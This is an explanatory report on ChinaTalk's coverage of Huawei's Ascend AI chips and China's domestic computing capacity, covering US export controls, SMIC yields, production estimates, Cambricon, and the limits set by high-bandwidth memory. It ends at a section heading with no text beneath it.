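# Jordan Schneider and ChinaTalk on Huawei's Ascend chips and China's domestic AI computing capacity

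## ChinaTalk's coverage of Chinese AI chips, and the background needed to follow it

ChinaTalk is a podcast and newsletter about China and technology. Jordan Schneider, its founder and editor-in-chief, studied history at Yale and worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater before going to China in 2017 for graduate study at Peking University. He started ChinaTalk during his three years in the country. He also had a job at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, where he mostly recorded podcasts, as he recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*. ChinaTalk is now also a small think tank with about five researchers. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, carries the podcast but has no editorial control over it.

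Since 2023, ChinaTalk has often covered whether China can make enough of its own AI chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend line. The United States restricts what China may buy from Nvidia, the American market leader, so how much AI Chinese companies can build and run depends partly on the chips Chinese factories produce.

Most of the technical analysis comes from Schneider's guests and contributing writers. The main guests are Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Doug O'Laughlin, who wrote the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge before joining Patel, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department and National Security Council official. Contributing writers produce the longer studies. In 2026, Aqib Zakaria counted China's computing power chip by chip in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and a day later Nick Corvino, under the same title, estimated it from the workloads that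 Chinese companies run. Schneider asks the questions and often gives his own view in response to someone else's numbers. Bylines can mislead. ChinaTalk's index credits the October 2025 post on why Huawei cannot catch Nvidia to Schneider and Eleanor Randolph, but the argument is McGuire's.

### What an AI chip is made of

An AI chip contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Beside them sit stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is built from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Packaging joins the dies and memory into one finished chip. The chip needs all of this to work, so a factory with a million good dies but enough memory for only a quarter of them can turn only 250,000 dies into finished chips.

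Memory speed matters because a chip can't use a model's stored values until they reach the die. Zakaria, in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, puts the memory speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C at 3.2 terabytes per second, against 8 for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Traffic between chips is slower still. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips can together draw 64 terabytes per second from their own memory but exchange only 14.4 with one another, so a cluster of many weak chips spends more of its time waiting than a cluster of a few strong ones. McGuire is more generous to Huawei on this point, recalling in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that US government analysts assumed China could link its chips together without loss. He thought the limit was how many chips there would be to link.

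Outside China, companies in several countries share the work. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the logic dies, and firms such as South Korea's Samsung make the memory. The factories depend on machines from a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers. China cannot buy the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print the finest patterns.

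Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and SMIC, the leading Chinese contract chipmaker, manufactures their dies. SMIC's process node, or manufacturing generation, is about 7 nanometres; smaller numbers mean denser transistors. CXMT is China's leading DRAM maker and the main domestic hope for HBM. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, Patel and O'Laughlin said that Huawei also has its own packaging plant and that the toolmaker SiCarrier is in effect part of Huawei.

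### Training, inference and the H100-equivalent

Developers use these chips for pre-training, post-training and inference. Pre-training is the first and largest training run, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Thousands of chips work in sync and constantly exchange updates, and the run can fail if the updates arrive late. Post-training refines the model, for example by rewarding good answers. Inference is running the finished model for users. During inference, the logic die often sits idle until data arrives from memory, so memory speed can matter more than calculation speed. A chip may therefore do well at inference but badly at pre-training.

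Analysts usually add up different chips in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. Zakaria divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations by the H100's. By this measure, the roughly 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia sold to China equal only about 224,000 H100s, or 0.15 each. Yet Zakaria thinks the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at inference because its memory is so fast. The unit is a fair guide to training power, but it poorly reflects how many users a country can serve.

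### The American controls

In May 2020 the US Commerce Department barred foreign factories that use American equipment from making Huawei's designs without a licence, and TSMC, Huawei's best manufacturer, stopped supplying the company that September. According to McGuire, Huawei then made no AI chips until 2024. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so outsiders can't say with confidence how many Ascend chips are Chinese-made.

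In October 2022 Washington banned the sale to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product, and restricted the tools for making advanced chips. The chip rule was based on both calculation speed and the speed of connections between chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the resulting chips as the A800 and H800. The Commerce Department closed that loophole in October 2023. Nvidia's next product for China was the H20, which had far less computing power but fast memory.

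Controls on HBM followed in December 2024. They covered memory sold separately, but memory packaged into a permitted chip could still be shipped. Patel complained that the government had signalled the ban for nine months, which gave Huawei time to stockpile.

The Trump administration then stopped H20 sales in April 2025, but by August it had allowed them again in return for a 15% fee. ChinaTalk discussed the deal in an *EMERGENCY POD* that month. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips. McGuire thought this was a bargaining tactic, since China could guarantee buyers for every domestic chip and still use all the Nvidia chips it could get.

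On 8 December 2025 the administration went further and approved sales of the much more powerful H200. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, the terms limited sales to approved customers and gave the US government 25% of the revenue. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, called the decision "a disaster" in another ChinaTalk *EMERGENCY POD*. The approval had little effect at first. According to the newsletter AI Central, the American terms required the chips to stay in China, but Beijing told companies to keep their Nvidia purchases for overseas operations, and in April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China.

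Chinese companies had meanwhile found other ways to reach Nvidia chips. Zakaria's largest category, about a million H100-equivalents, is computing power that they rent or operate abroad, much of it in Southeast Asia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department sought to restrict this by requiring licences for data centres in Malaysia and four other countries, a rule Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*. Companies also get chips through smuggling. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. US policy is still unsettled, but Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, expects something between deal-making with Beijing and strict enforcement. All this foreign hardware makes China's own chips harder to judge, because a good Chinese model doesn't prove that Chinese chips are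 good.

### The Ascend line

According to McGuire, TSMC made Huawei's first large AI chip, the Ascend 910 of 2019. He says it was on paper the most powerful in the world, ahead of Nvidia's V100, the leading chip at the time. McGuire concludes that Huawei can design good chips but has trouble getting them made.

The 910B came after the break with TSMC, and the 910C puts two 910B processors into one package. Zakaria's conversion puts the 910B at about a third of an H100 and the 910C at about three quarters, both on paper. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) summarised the schedule Huawei published in September 2025: the 950PR in early 2026, the 950DT at the end of that year, the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. Huawei promised that the 950 chips would use memory of its own design, but TrendForce later noted that it had not disclosed who makes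 that memory or where.

McGuire found it odd that both 950 models in Huawei's schedule have less computing power than the 910C. Huawei may have gone from two dies per chip to one. McGuire also raised the possibility that TSMC had made most of the earlier dies and that SMIC could not make as many. Huawei showed a faster schedule a year later, according to Somala and Bye (2026) in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, so the 2025 dates are no longer reliable for the later chips.

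### How the coverage moved

ChinaTalk's argument about Chinese chipmaking began in September 2023, when Patel and O'Laughlin came on to discuss the Kirin 9000S, the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. Zhang and Schneider (2023) published the conversation as *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*. SMIC had made the chip at roughly 7 nanometres, although the American export controls of October 2022 aimed to hold China at 14. Patel said this was on a par with the best that Intel was then selling.

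China's output of AI chips depended heavily on SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work. Patel doubted some commentators' claim that SMIC was throwing most of its output away, and he offered three pieces of evidence. A leaked figure put SMIC's defects per square centimetre at about twice TSMC's, which is respectable for a newcomer. Microscope images showed straight, clean structures. Phones with the new chip also had similar benchmark scores, whereas a troubled process at Samsung had produced differences of up to 10% between supposedly identical chips. Patel called this evidence soft, but he thought it was enough to reject a yield of 10%.

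A factory that makes phone chips well can still struggle with Ascends, because AI chips are several times larger and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model of yield, the share of good dies is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 82% of one-square-centimetre dies would work, but only 30% of six-square-centimetre dies would.

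In the episode, Schneider argued that China could not make even 28-nanometre chips without Western equipment and support. He had just visited a trade fair with some 600 companies in the supply chain, and counted about four as domestic Chinese players. He thought it "extremely difficult — if not probably impossible" for China to replicate the whole chain. Patel accepted that China depended on Western tools but did not find this reassuring. He compared the supply chain to a 200-piece puzzle from which Washington had removed only a few pieces, which China could make itself, whereas nobody could replace a hundred. On this reading, the phone chip was evidence of weak controls more than of Chinese self-sufficiency.

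In April 2025 Patel told Schneider, who mostly asked questions, that Huawei had connected Ascend chips across 16 racks into a system with two to three times the performance of Nvidia's best rack. The system drew about four times the power (550 kilowatts against 140), which Patel thought China could supply because it builds power stations readily. Huawei still had TSMC dies and a stockpile of foreign memory, and its supplier SMIC was still buying advanced equipment. Patel expected Huawei to increase production unless the United States improved its strategy.

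In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published that September, Patel's firm SemiAnalysis still forecast plenty of logic dies, but it now expected a shortage of HBM to limit the number of finished chips.

McGuire's episode followed on 8 October 2025, and its mood was quite different. McGuire argued that the measure that counts is chip quality multiplied by quantity. He said Huawei was stuck at 7 nanometres and short of memory while Nvidia improved on both counts every year, so the gap would widen. Schneider found this "very compelling" and pointed out that McGuire had borrowed many of his assumptions from people bullish on Huawei. Schneider also rejected the claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that China was "nanoseconds behind", calling it "patently false".

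Schneider agreed for a reason of his own. He said China came to dominate electric cars and solar panels against Western industries that were weak or barely trying, but in chips it faces the best-funded supply chain in the world. That seems a sound objection to a lazy analogy, though it can't be used to estimate how many chips Huawei will make. His proposal to round China's other chip designers "down to zero" has held up less well, since in Zakaria's later count Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and the rest account for more than a fifth of the computing power in Chinese-designed chips.

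Patel and McGuire disagreed less than their episode titles suggest. Patel forecast Huawei's output against its own past, while McGuire compared it with Nvidia's. Huawei could double production every year and still fall further behind Nvidia. Both wanted tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, but they disagreed about how well the existing controls work. Patel thought loopholes would let Huawei grow, while McGuire thought the controls were already holding it back.

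Schneider has since put the West's lead in advanced chips at ten to one or higher. The description of his December 2025 appearance on Unsupervised Learning's *Jordan Schneider, Host of China Talk, on AI Race* (2025) gives a 10-to-15-fold advantage. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, which The Spillover's *Jordan Schneider Thinks the Real AI Race Is About Compute, Not Models* (2026) dates to 28 July 2026, he put the lead at between 10 and 13 to one and expected it to last five years. He said one can "count up the fabs and the tools" and compare what TSMC, Samsung and Intel will produce with what Huawei and SMIC will. He thought the best Chinese models were by then only five or six months behind, but that training a model takes far less computing power than serving it to customers at scale, and that China would need its chips at home.

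Schneider's ten-to-one ratio does not closely match ChinaTalk's own published count. Zakaria estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of some 20 million worldwide, which puts the rest of the world ahead by about six to one. The lead reaches ten to one only at the bottom of his range, 1.8 million. But his total includes imported, smuggled and rented chips. Chinese-designed chips alone come to about 904,000, and the world total is some 22 times that. Schneider's figure falls between the two, and he applied it to both chip production and access to cloud computing, which may have different ratios, so it is safer to treat it as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

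## How many Ascend chips China can make, and how they compare with Nvidia's

Schneider's ten-to-one ratio compares total computing output, which by McGuire's rule is chip performance multiplied by the number of chips. Huawei can therefore make up for weak chips by making more of them. McGuire said this would not work with Pentium IIs, but thought any reasonably sophisticated AI chip would serve. Epoch AI, the research group behind Somala and Bye's comparison, estimates that in 2026 Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about a seventh of the performance on paper. Because these two shortfalls multiply, Huawei has roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's computing output, a gap about twice as wide as the one Schneider described in July.

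### Performance per chip

McGuire took his performance figures from the product plans that Huawei and Nvidia published in 2025. In the ChinaTalk interview, he said Nvidia's best chip had about four times the performance of Huawei's best, and he expected the ratio to reach 26 by the third quarter of 2027. Two months later, in his paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, he gave a ratio of five for 2025 and 17 for late 2027.

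The later figures are closer to what Epoch found in 2026. Epoch compares the chips on 4-bit calculations, a low-precision format that lets a chip do more calculations per second. Nvidia's B300 peaks at 13.5 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second) and the Ascend 950 at 2, a ratio of 6.75. Epoch expects the ratio to be about 17.5 in 2027. Such forecasts depend on both Nvidia and Huawei releasing their chips on time. Epoch mentions reports that Nvidia's denser Rubin Ultra systems have slipped to 2028, and it expects the Rubin Ultra chip to be 9 to 18 times as fast as the Ascend 960.

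Huawei has also brought its dates forward. McGuire told Schneider that Huawei would not have a chip as good as the H100 until the last quarter of 2027, five years after Nvidia. In September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, scheduled the Ascend 960DT for the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR for the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If Huawei keeps to this schedule, it will trail Nvidia by a little over four years. However, launching a chip is easier than making it in volume, and Huawei admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

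McGuire was right that the 2026 chips would be slower than the 910C, at least at the precisions both support. Zakaria rates the 910C at about three quarters of an H100, and Epoch puts the 950 at about half of one. The 950 gains something from its newer number formats, however. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists 4-bit calculation in its specifications for the 950PR but not for the 910C.

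Nvidia's lead is smaller per dollar. Epoch guesses that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 has 3.4 times the computing power per dollar, and the two chips are level on memory speed per dollar. The guess is shaky because, in September 2026, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that Huawei had just raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing tight supplies of components.

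### Why Huawei shrank its dies

According to Epoch, the 950 has two dies rather than the one McGuire suspected, but each has shrunk from about 665 square millimetres to about 400. Epoch thinks Huawei probably made them smaller to improve yield. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

The simple yield formula e^(−AD), where A is die area and D is defect density, gives a rough estimate of how much Huawei could gain from smaller dies. If 30% of the 665 mm² dies work, as McGuire assumed in his more generous case, the defect density is about 0.18 per square centimetre. At that density, about 48% of 400 mm² dies would work.

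Smaller dies also waste less space at the edge of the wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts them. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 large dies, of which 24 are good, or 140 small ones, of which nearly 70 are good. At two dies per chip, and before any losses in packaging, that is enough for 12 of the 910C or about 34 of the 950. The 950 has about two thirds of the 910C's computing power, so a wafer of 950s provides nearly twice as much in total as a wafer of 910Cs. By McGuire's rule this is a good trade, even though it makes Huawei's flagship look worse when chips are compared one to one.

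The gain depends on SMIC's newer process producing as few defects as its older one, which is doubtful. Epoch says the 950 uses the newer process, N+3. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) estimated yields on N+3 and its successor at about 20%, because the factory must print each layer in many passes. It described the older N+2 as SMIC's most stable advanced process. If the 20% yield applies to the 950's dies, a wafer gives about 14 chips and the advantage over the 910C disappears.

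Even with good yields, SMIC's N+3 process would be well behind TSMC's. N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process that makes Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch expects TSMC to keep that twofold lead through 2030. Huawei has promised to double performance in each of its next two generations, but Epoch expects the process change to increase density by only about 20%. Most of the gain therefore has to come from putting more silicon into each package, which brings back the yield problem.

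### McGuire's wafer estimate

McGuire also asked what it would take for Huawei to match Nvidia by numbers alone. He assumed that Nvidia would make 7 to 8 million chips in 2027. At 26 Ascends for each of them, Huawei would need about 200 million. He then assumed that 30% of dies and 75% of finished packages would work. With 80 candidate dies on a wafer, the sum is:

80 × 0.30 × 0.75 = 18 chips per wafer

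200 million ÷ 18 ≈ 11 million wafers

That agrees with the 11 million McGuire gave Schneider, which he compared with TSMC's total of 17 million wafers a year. But the figure assumes one die per Ascend. The 910C and the 950 each contain two, which would double the requirement to 22 million wafers if both dies are large. McGuire also listed an allocation factor of 50%, meaning half of China's advanced wafers would go to Ascends and the rest to phones and other products. His 11 million leaves this out. With it, China would need capacity for 22 million wafers at one die per chip, or 44 million at two.

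In McGuire's pessimistic case, 10% of dies and half of the packages work. Each wafer then gives four chips, so Huawei would need 50 million wafers. McGuire told Schneider that this would take TSMC's entire capacity, but the same method gives nearly three times TSMC's capacity, before applying his 25% allocation.

The errors so far make Huawei look stronger than it is, but McGuire's ratio of 26 makes it look weaker. At his later ratio of 17, Huawei needs about 130 million chips, or about 7 million wafers at one die per chip. SemiAnalysis forecasts that SMIC will be able to process 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, or just under a million a year, and calls this conservative. Even with perfect yields and one die per chip, 130 million Ascends would take 1.6 million wafers, which is still more than SMIC could process in a year, so McGuire's conclusion holds after every correction to his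 arithmetic.

Schneider questioned whether this was the right test, since Nvidia sells to the world and Huawei mostly to China. McGuire partly agreed. He said the United States had well over half of the world's computing power, so comparing China with the United States alone would shrink the gap by less than half. He also accepted that China might support one serious AI company if it gave that company everything. This concession seems more important, because a country can have a frontier lab without matching Nvidia's output.

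### How many Ascends Huawei makes

Published estimates of Huawei's output differ about fourfold for 2025 alone, partly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Year | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | 200,000 | Finished AI chips |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 805,000 | Finished Ascends, with dies from TSMC or SMIC |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Finished Ascends |
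| Bloomberg | 2026 | 600,000 | Finished Ascends, some with stockpiled dies |
| SemiAnalysis | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs that Chinese-made HBM could support |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Finished Ascends, with memory from any source |

Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies makes it hard to infer anything about SMIC from Ascend totals. SemiAnalysis estimates the stockpile at more than 2.9 million dies, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. It counts 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those chips contain at least two million dies, and making them would have used about 2.6 million if a quarter of the packages failed. TSMC alone could have supplied nearly all of them, so the totals don't rule out McGuire's suspicion that SMIC had made few or none of the 910-series dies.

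SemiAnalysis believed that SMIC was making plenty of dies. It expected SMIC to have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and thought that at most 20,000 would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". That must be a mistake for millions per year, since 20,000 wafers a month have room for only 1.6 million candidate dies a month. Millions per year is plausible, because at a 30% yield those wafers would give nearly six million good dies a year, more than Huawei has enough memory for.

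Bloomberg's projections for 2025 and 2026 also count dies already in Huawei's inventory, according to the article as reproduced by the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. McGuire read the 600,000 figure as a doubling from about 300,000 in 2025, and told Schneider that this validated the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000. SemiAnalysis had already called the official number "significantly off the mark", and Epoch's later estimate supports SemiAnalysis.

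McGuire's paper for the Council on Foreign Relations attributes to SemiAnalysis a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. SemiAnalysis had already forecast 805,000 for that year, and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. As a result, McGuire presented 800,000 chips in 2025 as a "very aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimate, when it was close to SemiAnalysis's forecast. Schneider was more accurate in the interview when he said Patel would not disagree with 600,000 to 700,000. That fits SemiAnalysis's count of 910Cs for 2025, but not its forecast for 2026.

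SemiAnalysis's forecast that production would fall in 2026 looks wrong. Epoch's figure of 1.5 million chips is about five times as high, and The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to make the same number. Half of Epoch's total is 950PRs, which use slower memory instead of HBM, and much of the rest uses stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. Only about 240,000 chips use Chinese-made HBM, so SemiAnalysis was roughly right about the narrower quantity it was measuring, production with domestic HBM. Patel's more general prediction on ChinaTalk in April 2025, that Huawei would increase production, has held up.

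McGuire's conclusion has held up better than his chip counts, because Nvidia's growth offset his error in counting Ascends. He told Schneider that, adjusted for quality, America's output was approaching 50 times China's. Epoch's estimate for 2026 is half that. In the paper, McGuire calculated that Huawei would produce under 3% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 if it made a million chips, and 4% if it made two million. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output. That puts Huawei at just under 4% of Nvidia's computing power, and at most 6% within Epoch's range.

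He also predicted that Huawei could not meet demand in China. The price rise and Huawei's admission about supply both support this prediction, and The Straits Times reports that limited production capacity is holding back Huawei's sales.

### Cambricon and the other designers

Schneider rounded China's other chip designers "down to zero" because he thought none of them would do dramatically better than Huawei soon. Zakaria's count in ChinaTalk includes Cambricon, the leading start-up among them, but ChinaTalk does not appear to have published a separate piece on the company, so Schneider's remark is the view on record.

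It was already doubtful as a statement about size. Six weeks before the episode, Yeo and Li (2025), in *China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek*, reported a profit of 1.03 billion yuan, against a loss of 533 million a year earlier. Cambricon's revenue for the whole of 2025 rose more than fivefold to 6.5 billion yuan, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Giant Cambricon Posts First Annual Profit* (2026). It took in another 9.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and its target for the year is 13.5 billion, according to 可 (2026) in *明年芯片出货超100万颗？*. That target is worth about $2 billion, or about a sixth of Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026, according to the figure in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

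Cambricon's continued growth depends largely on SMIC. TrendForce estimates that its main chip, the Siyuan 590, uses SMIC's N+2 process, for which Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu, Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX also compete. According to TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production*, Bloomberg reported a plan to raise output from about 142,000 chips in 2025 to 500,000 in 2026, but also that only 20% of the 590s and newer 690s produced work. Cambricon's revenue target implies that sales will only double in 2026, so it has probably missed the production plan unless its prices have fallen sharply. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (2026) also cites supply constraints, as well as stronger domestic competition.

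Cambricon is nonetheless preparing for much higher sales. Its inventory reached 11.7 billion yuan in September 2026, more than double the level at the end of 2025. Its revenue target for 2026 to 2028 is at least 100 billion yuan in total (郑, 2026, *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*), which would leave more than 86 billion for the last two years. Those sales may depend heavily on the Siyuan 690. TrendForce expected its mass production to slip to the second half of 2026, and in October Cambricon's chairman, Chen Tianshi, declined to give investors shipment figures for it. He also denied that the company had ever told investors it would ship a million chips.

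The other designers are smaller or harder to measure. Alibaba designs its own chips but is also one of the customers whose orders support Huawei's revenue forecast. According to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue*, Moore Threads had revenue of 1.74 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. It was still making a small loss. MetaX expects to make a profit in the first nine months of the year, on revenue of 2.5 to 3.1 billion yuan.

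Schneider's reason for dismissing these companies has held up better than the dismissal itself. TrendForce estimates that the Siyuan 590 is only 15 to 20% faster than the chip Cambricon launched in 2021, so Huawei's technical lead in China looks fairly safe. Leaving these companies out of the total also does little to weaken McGuire's case. If they add to Huawei's output in the same proportion as in Zakaria's count, the Chinese total rises from just under 4% of Nvidia's to about 5%. They also rely on the same supply of SMIC wafers as Huawei, so some of Cambricon's growth may reduce Huawei's output.

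### Electric cars, solar panels and "nanoseconds"

Schneider objects to comparing chips with electric cars and solar panels because the competition in chips is stronger. In the ChinaTalk interview, he said Ford had not cared about electric cars, whereas Huawei and SMIC are up against "the flagship of global capitalism". McGuire added that the chipmaking machines China cannot buy are the most complicated ever built.

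The objection is weaker within China, where Huawei does not have to win in an open market. Schneider more or less said so later in the same conversation, when he described how Chinese suppliers of ships, electric cars and phones gradually took market share as their capacity grew. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has since collapsed, so the analogy looks sound for that market.

Schneider said Jensen Huang made his "nanoseconds behind" remark to ridicule people who thought China could not manufacture AI chips or was years behind. He thought Huang knew China was further behind than that and was shaping a story that would let Nvidia sell there. He argued that Nvidia's engineers must have taken Huawei's hardware apart, and that Nvidia owed its $4 trillion valuation to its lead. The valuation is weak evidence of that lead, since investors could value Nvidia highly for its sales outside China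 no matter how good Huawei's chips were. The product plans are much stronger evidence. Epoch estimates that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's.

McGuire blamed Washington's change to its export rules. While the limit was fixed, Nvidia gained little by praising Huawei. Once officials began to allow chips slightly better than China's best, any exaggeration of Chinese progress became an argument for selling China faster chips.

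There is a reasonable case for selling Nvidia's chips to China if Huawei can supply the country anyway, because a ban would then give up revenue and push Chinese developers off American hardware. McGuire says concern about competition from Huawei helped persuade the Trump administration to approve the H200. He argues that Huawei cannot supply China, so Nvidia's chips would add to Chinese computing power without displacing domestic ones. He calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Epoch's figures support him, since three million H200s have more than three times the computing power of all the Ascends it expects Huawei to make in 2026.

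SemiAnalysis likewise argued that China's pursuit of self-sufficiency predates the controls, so Nvidia's sales would meet China's needs in the meantime without slowing that pursuit. But it wrote that Washington should raise the limit sooner if Huawei, Cambricon and CXMT increased production faster than expected, and Huawei has done that by SemiAnalysis's own forecast. SemiAnalysis's test for allowing faster chips, though, was whether China could ship large numbers of a chip competitive with the H20E, a version of the H20 with extra memory. The 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's estimated output in 2026, has only half the memory speed of the 910C, so it is a poor candidate for meeting that test.

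## Why high-bandwidth memory limits production

Memory limits Huawei's chip production more than logic dies do. SemiAnalysis expected Chinese-made HBM to be enough for at most 300,000 910Cs in 2026, but expected enough logic dies for more than five million.

Without fast memory, the extra dies are of little use. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's stored values again for every token, which is a word or part of a word. The 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory and reads 3.2 terabytes per second, so it can read its whole memory only 25 times a second, however fast it calculates. The chip can use each reading to serve many users at once, but this doesn't speed up any single user's answer.

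HBM is fast because it has so many connections. Manufacturers stack DRAM dies and join them with vertical wires. The stack sits beside the logic die on an interposer, a slab of silicon with thousands of short, densely packed wires. Ordinary memory sends its data across a circuit board, which has room for far fewer wires.

### The stockpile

Chinese companies bought as much foreign HBM as they could before the American ban of December 2024. In the April 2025 episode of ChinaTalk, Patel's figures gave a simple estimate of how far it would go:

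13 million stacks ÷ 8 stacks per 910C ≈ 1.6 million chips

According to SemiAnalysis, Samsung supplied 11.4 million of those stacks and shipped seven million of them, more than half of China's stockpile, in the month between the announcement of the ban and its enforcement.

The 1.6 million figure is an upper limit, because some stacks went to other companies and each failed package wastes eight good stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile and that 80% of its packages work. On those assumptions, Huawei had about 10.4 million stacks and used 7.6 million by the end of 2025. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough to make 280,000 more 910Cs, and Epoch expects Huawei to use them up in 2026. Controlled memory kept reaching China after the ban, at several times the price buyers elsewhere pay, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth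 memory shortage bites* (2026).

### The three parts of a stack

Once the foreign memory runs out, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT. In *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, Zakaria (2025) examined what would hold CXMT back in making the DRAM dies and the base die beneath them, and in bonding the stack. He found that some obstacles arise because CXMT cannot buy the machines it needs, and others because it does not yet have the manufacturing experience.

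The memory industry calls its recent DRAM generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1α, 1β and 1γ, each with smaller memory cells than the last. In 2025 CXMT was making 1z, which is good enough for HBM3, while the three leading makers (SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States) were shipping 1γ. The hardest steps form the contacts that join each cell to its wiring. EUV machines make this easier, but Micron got as far as 1β without them by patterning a single layer in several rounds. Zakaria thinks CXMT can also reach 1β this way, but he expects it to stall at 1γ, which would make HBM4E and later generations difficult.

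The obstacle here is equipment, though it may be a smaller one than Zakaria suggests. He says Micron uses EUV for only one layer at 1γ, and he cites estimates that EUV improves yield by 3 to 5% and removes 20 to 30% of the process steps. On those estimates, production without EUV would be slower and more expensive, but a government could choose to subsidise it.

Zakaria is less worried about etching, which cuts the deep holes for the memory cells and the vertical wires. The wires need holes 3 to 5 micrometres wide, and the Chinese toolmaker AMEC advertises a machine that can cut holes as narrow as 1 micrometre. But he concedes that the advertised specifications may be exaggerated, and he reports that China meets only about 15% of its own needs for advanced etching. In its DRAM, CXMT has also struggled to adopt the high-κ metal gate, a transistor design that leaks less power. The tools are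 available, but CXMT lacks experience. Memory cells on the same wafer cannot withstand the heat of the standard process, so CXMT has to develop its own process by experiment.

The base die passes data between the stack and the logic die, and it sets the stack's maximum speed. HBM4's 2,048 data connections carry about 2 terabytes per second in total at the industry minimum of 8 gigabits per second each. Memory makers used to build base dies on their own DRAM lines, but from about HBM4 the best base dies need an advanced logic process. SK Hynix and Samsung use one and exceed 10 gigabits per second per connection. Micron kept to a DRAM process for HBM4, and Zakaria estimates that CXMT would lose about 10% of memory speed by doing the same.

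Even Micron has turned to TSMC for its HBM4E base die. CXMT could use a 12-nanometre base die, which should be within SMIC's abilities. But the versions that suit the most demanding AI chips use 5 nanometres or less, and SMIC lacks the EUV machines to make those well. TSMC could probably supply these dies to CXMT legally, but the experts Zakaria spoke to thought it might refuse.

Bonding depends much more on experience. Samsung and Micron bond one layer at a time, while SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with an epoxy compound, which is faster and removes heat better. CXMT is reportedly adopting SK Hynix's method, but thin dies tend to warp in the process, and the compound has to suit each maker's process. SK Hynix developed its compound over several years with the Japanese company Namics, which supplies it exclusively. CXMT will probably need years of work with a Chinese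 supplier to reach a high yield.

Zakaria says the export controls do not cover the bonding machines. SemiAnalysis says they cover some advanced ones, but that older machines can do the job more slowly at little extra cost. By either account, CXMT can get the equipment it needs.

Small losses add up quickly in a stack, because one bad layer can ruin all the others. If each layer succeeds 95% of the time, a stack of eight works with a probability of:

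0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

So a third of the stacks fail. With 12 layers, the share that work falls to 54%, and with 16 to 44%.

### CXMT's progress against the forecasts

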